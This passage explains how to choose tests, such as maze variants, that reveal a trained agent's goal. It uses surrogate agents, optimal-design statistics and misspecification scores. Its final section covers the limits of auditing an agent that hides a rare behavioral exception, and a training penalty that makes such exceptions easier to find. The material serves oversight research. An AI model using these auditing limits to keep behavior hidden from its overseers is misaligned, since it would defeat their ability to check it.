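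They applied this to nine networks that read handwritten digits and seven that recognize objects in small photographs. For the digits, 30 people judged 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary ones. A network that models what each digit looks like predicted their judgments best, although networks trained only to assign labels did better on the ordinary images. For the objects, a network that combines both approaches did best overall. None of the networks predicted people's judgments as well as other people's judgments did.

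A controversial stimulus is useful because a person's answer must contradict at least one of the two networks. But each network is a single trained copy, and another copy of the same kind might have agreed with the person. The researchers acknowledge that if copies differ in unpredictable ways, a kind of network will get a lower score than it should, and they suggest using several copies of each kind. In the maze example, the method corresponds to training one surrogate per goal and choosing a maze where the two surrogates act differently, which is how an investigator chooses maze B.

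The same paper describes expected information gain as ideal but hard to apply to complex networks without strong assumptions. It is easier to apply to an agent in a maze with a few possible outcomes. Running a trained agent takes little time compared with training it, so the investigator can run every surrogate on every candidate test and calculate the information gain directly.

### Checking a set of tests on surrogates left out of the choice

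Hainy and colleagues score a set of tests without estimating the probability of every pattern of results. They simulate the results many times under each candidate model, then train a standard machine-learning classifier, such as a random forest, to guess which model produced them. The best set of tests is the one where the classifier makes the fewest mistakes. The method only requires that each model can be simulated, and they used it to compare models of how epidemics spread and of how bacteria multiply inside immune cells.

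Each simulation consists of picking a goal, picking a surrogate for that goal, and running the surrogate on the whole set of tests. The classifier then guesses the goal from the results. Its error should be measured on surrogates it did not train on, not merely on new runs of the ones it trained on.

Suppose an investigator has ten surrogates per goal and ten mazes like B, where each surrogate's behavior depends only on its seed. There are 1,024 possible patterns of behavior across the mazes, so the chance that all 20 surrogates have different patterns is 83%. A classifier can then memorize which pattern belongs to which goal. It will make no mistakes on new runs of the same 20 surrogates, but it can only guess the goal of a new surrogate. Hainy and colleagues say that testing on the training data does no harm as long as it leaves the ranking of the experiments unchanged. With 20 surrogates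 it could easily change the ranking, because ten useless mazes would look perfect.

### Preparing for the best imitator

All the rules so far except Golan and colleagues' 2022 method average over the surrogates. A worst-case rule instead chooses tests by how well the most misleading surrogate for the wrong goal could imitate the right one. Statisticians have studied a rule of this kind since 1975, when Atkinson and Fedorov introduced T-optimality for choosing between two formulas that might describe the same data.

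Dette, Melas and Shpilev (2013), in *Robust T-optimal discriminating designs*, define it as follows. The experimenter fixes one formula, η₂, with all its parameters, and lets the rival formula η₁ choose its parameters θ₁ freely. A design is a set of points x with a share w(x) of the measurements at each. Its score is

T = min over θ₁ of Σ_x w(x) × (η₁(x, θ₁) − η₂(x))²,

and the best design is the one with the highest score. The minimum means that the rival gets to fit the chosen measurements as closely as it can.

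*Optimal discrimination designs* (Dette and Titoff, 2009) gives an example in which the fixed formula is the curve 1 + x + x³, for x between −1 and 1, and the rival is any straight line. An experimenter who considers only the line 1 + x would measure only at the two ends, where it differs most from the curve. But the line 1 + 2x passes through both end points of the curve, so those measurements could never rule out a straight line. The T-optimal design uses four points, −1, −½, ½ and 1, for example with a sixth of the measurements at each end and a third at each inner point. The best-fitting line, 1 + 1.75x, is still off by ¼ at each point.

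In this example, the line 1 + x corresponds to a single surrogate. If we choose the test on which that surrogate differs most from the other goal, another surrogate for the same goal might still behave as an agent with the other goal would on that test.

Dette and Titoff also show that when the two formulas differ only slightly, the T-optimal design makes a standard statistical test as likely as possible to detect the difference. But the experimenter must fix one formula completely, and a wrong guess can make the design much less effective. Dette and colleagues show this with two standard dose-response curves. They calculated the best design for a baseline response of −0.25 when the true baseline was −1. Over much of the range they considered for another parameter, this design achieved less than 15% of the separation achieved by the best design for the true baseline. An experimenter would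 need more than six times as many measurements to make up for that.

The experimenter can reduce this dependence by averaging the score over the possible values of the fixed formula's parameters, or by choosing the design with the best worst-case score. *Efficient computation of Bayesian optimal discriminating designs* (2015) describes the averaged version as a problem with an extremely large number of competing models, which the usual algorithms cannot solve in reasonable time. An experimenter with a few hundred surrogates has a much smaller problem, because they can score each maze by running every surrogate in it.

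### When caution discards good tests

The simplest worst-case rule for the mouse is to accept a maze only if every cheese surrogate acts differently from every corner surrogate. Mazes A, B and C all fail, so the rule cannot rank them. It would also reject a maze where 99% of cheese surrogates and 1% of corner surrogates go to the cheese, although that maze would give an expected 0.92 bits of information about the goal.

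Whether such a maze passes depends on how many surrogates the investigator trains. The chance that none of them deviates and the maze passes is 90% with five surrogates per goal and 13% with 100. Under this rule, an investigator therefore loses good tests by training more surrogates, which should never happen.

The rule is more useful for sets of tests. Suppose 20% of cheese surrogates miss the cheese in each maze, no cheese surrogate misses it in more than one maze, and corner surrogates never reach it. Each maze on its own fails the rule and gives 0.61 bits. But any two mazes together give a full bit, because every cheese surrogate reaches the cheese in at least one of them.

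Caution also makes sense when the investigator doesn't know how common the deviating policies are, for example because diversity training produced them. Preparing for all of them could then work better than averaging over them with arbitrary weights.

Even then, it matters how the investigator measures the worst case. Suppose the investigator doesn't know whether the target's training included displaced cheese, and the developer will reveal this only after the test. The investigator has to pick the maze first but can choose the right surrogates later. The invented figures below show the value of each of two mazes.

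| Maze | With displaced cheese in training | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| D | 1 bit | 0.05 bits |
| E | 0.2 bits | 0.1 bits |

Suppose these are also the best values that any maze can reach under each kind of training. An investigator who maximizes the lowest number of bits will choose E, which guarantees 0.1 bits, while D guarantees only 0.05. But no maze gives much information if the training had no displaced cheese, so this choice gives up 0.8 bits in one case to gain 0.05 in the other.

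Dette and colleagues avoid this by dividing each score by the best possible score in the same case. Maze D then reaches 100% of the best score with displaced cheese and 50% without it, while E reaches 20% and 100%. D's lower figure is 50% and E's is 20%, so the investigator chooses D.

### When the surrogates misrepresent the target

All these scores assume that the target comes from the same population as the surrogates. In *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification*, Catanach and Das (2023) warn that when the model used to plan experiments is wrong, the planner may keep repeating similar experiments and collect poor data, because its calculation allows for uncertainty within the model but not for the chance that the model is wrong.

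They propose two further scores. Expected generalized information gain measures how far the experimenter's conclusions will move toward the truth when the results come from a different model than the one used to interpret them. For the mouse it is

Σ_G P(G) Σ_x P*(x | G) × log₂[P(x | G) / P(x)],

where P stands for the probabilities that the investigator gets from the surrogates and P* for the true ones. If the two agree, this equals the ordinary expected information gain. If they don't, it can be negative, which means that the test will mislead the investigator on average.

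Suppose the target's training included so little displaced cheese that only 30% of cheese-trained agents like it go to the displaced cheese in both maze A and maze C. The investigator still expects 80% in A and 60% in C. Maze A then has a score of −0.22 bits, and maze C has a score of 0.12 bits. Maze A is misleading on average whenever the true share is below 52%, and maze C only when it is below 16%.

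Maze C's score also depends heavily on the investigator's belief that corner-trained agents never go to the cheese there. If even one in a thousand does, the score is minus infinity, because the investigator would rule out that agent's true goal with certainty. Mixing a random policy into every goal's predictions with a weight of 5%, as described earlier, keeps the score finite. The predicted share of corner surrogates that go to the cheese rises from 0 to 2.5%, so a walk to the cheese becomes strong evidence against the corner goal, not proof.

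The true probabilities are unknown, so Catanach and Das suggest scoring an experiment against a set of plausible alternatives. An investigator who has trained surrogates under several recipes already has such a set. They can generate results with the surrogates from one recipe, interpret them with the surrogates from another, and see which tests still give a positive score. Catanach and Das demonstrated their scores on a spring system and a model of an F-16 aircraft, both simple enough to have exact formulas, so their examples don't show how well this works with trained agents.

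The other score, expected discriminatory information, measures how well an experiment can detect that the model is wrong. The best test by this score may reveal nothing about the goal. If all 200 surrogates start an ordinary maze by going up, running the target there gives 0 bits of information about its goal. But if the target goes left, the investigator learns that the surrogates are poor stand-ins and the probabilities calculated from them deserve little trust. One or two such runs before the main test take very little effort.

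### Limits on finding hidden behavior

Even well-chosen tests can't always reveal what an agent will do. Shihab and colleagues prove this for an auditor who can place an agent in any situation and learn the exact probabilities of its actions there. In their example, the environment sends the agent at random down one of M branches. The reward is the same whatever the agent does, so every policy is optimal. Each of the M candidate policies takes an unusual action on its own branch and the usual actions everywhere else.

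With 1,000 branches and 100 queries, the auditor has a 10% chance of trying the right branch. Otherwise, 900 candidates remain, and guessing among them adds 0.1 percentage points to the total. So the chance of identifying the policy is at most 10.1%, whichever queries the auditor chooses. Reaching 90% takes 899 queries.

The result depends on each query separating only a few policies from the rest. In general, if any one query can separate at most b of the M policies, then n queries identify the policy with probability at most (nb + 1)/M. Having many optimal policies isn't enough to make the task hard. The open 5 by 5 grid has 70 shortest routes, but an auditor can identify the agent's route in eight queries by asking for its move in each cell it reaches. Half of the routes start by going left and half by going up, so the first answer rules out 35 of them.

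The bound also applies to identifying the policy, whereas the investigator wants to know the goal. Suppose there are 1,000 mazes with displaced cheese and 1,000 surrogates per goal. Each surrogate goes to the wrong place in one maze, and no two surrogates with the same goal do so in the same maze. Identifying the target's exact policy would take hundreds of tests. But in any one maze, 99.9% of cheese surrogates and 0.1% of corner surrogates go to the cheese, so a single run provides 0.99 bits of information about the goal.

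The bound matters when the hidden exception is itself the concern, for example if an agent pursues the cheese everywhere except in one rare kind of maze. Surrogates help only if some of them share the exception and so show where to look. Otherwise the investigator has to search, which takes much longer if the investigator sees only individual actions instead of exact probabilities. Suppose the agent might deviate in any of 64 places, and in one of them it chooses an action 52% of the time instead of 50%. Detecting this takes on the order of 160,000 observations, according to Shihab and colleagues.

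A developer can make the search easier during training by using a penalty that Shihab and colleagues propose for departing from a trusted reference policy. In a 6 by 6 grid with 252 shortest routes, a penalty weight of 0.02 left 16 routes within 0.01 of the best penalized score, and a weight of 0.1 left only the reference route. The developer must already have a reference policy they trust, and the method can't help an investigator whose target agent has finished training.
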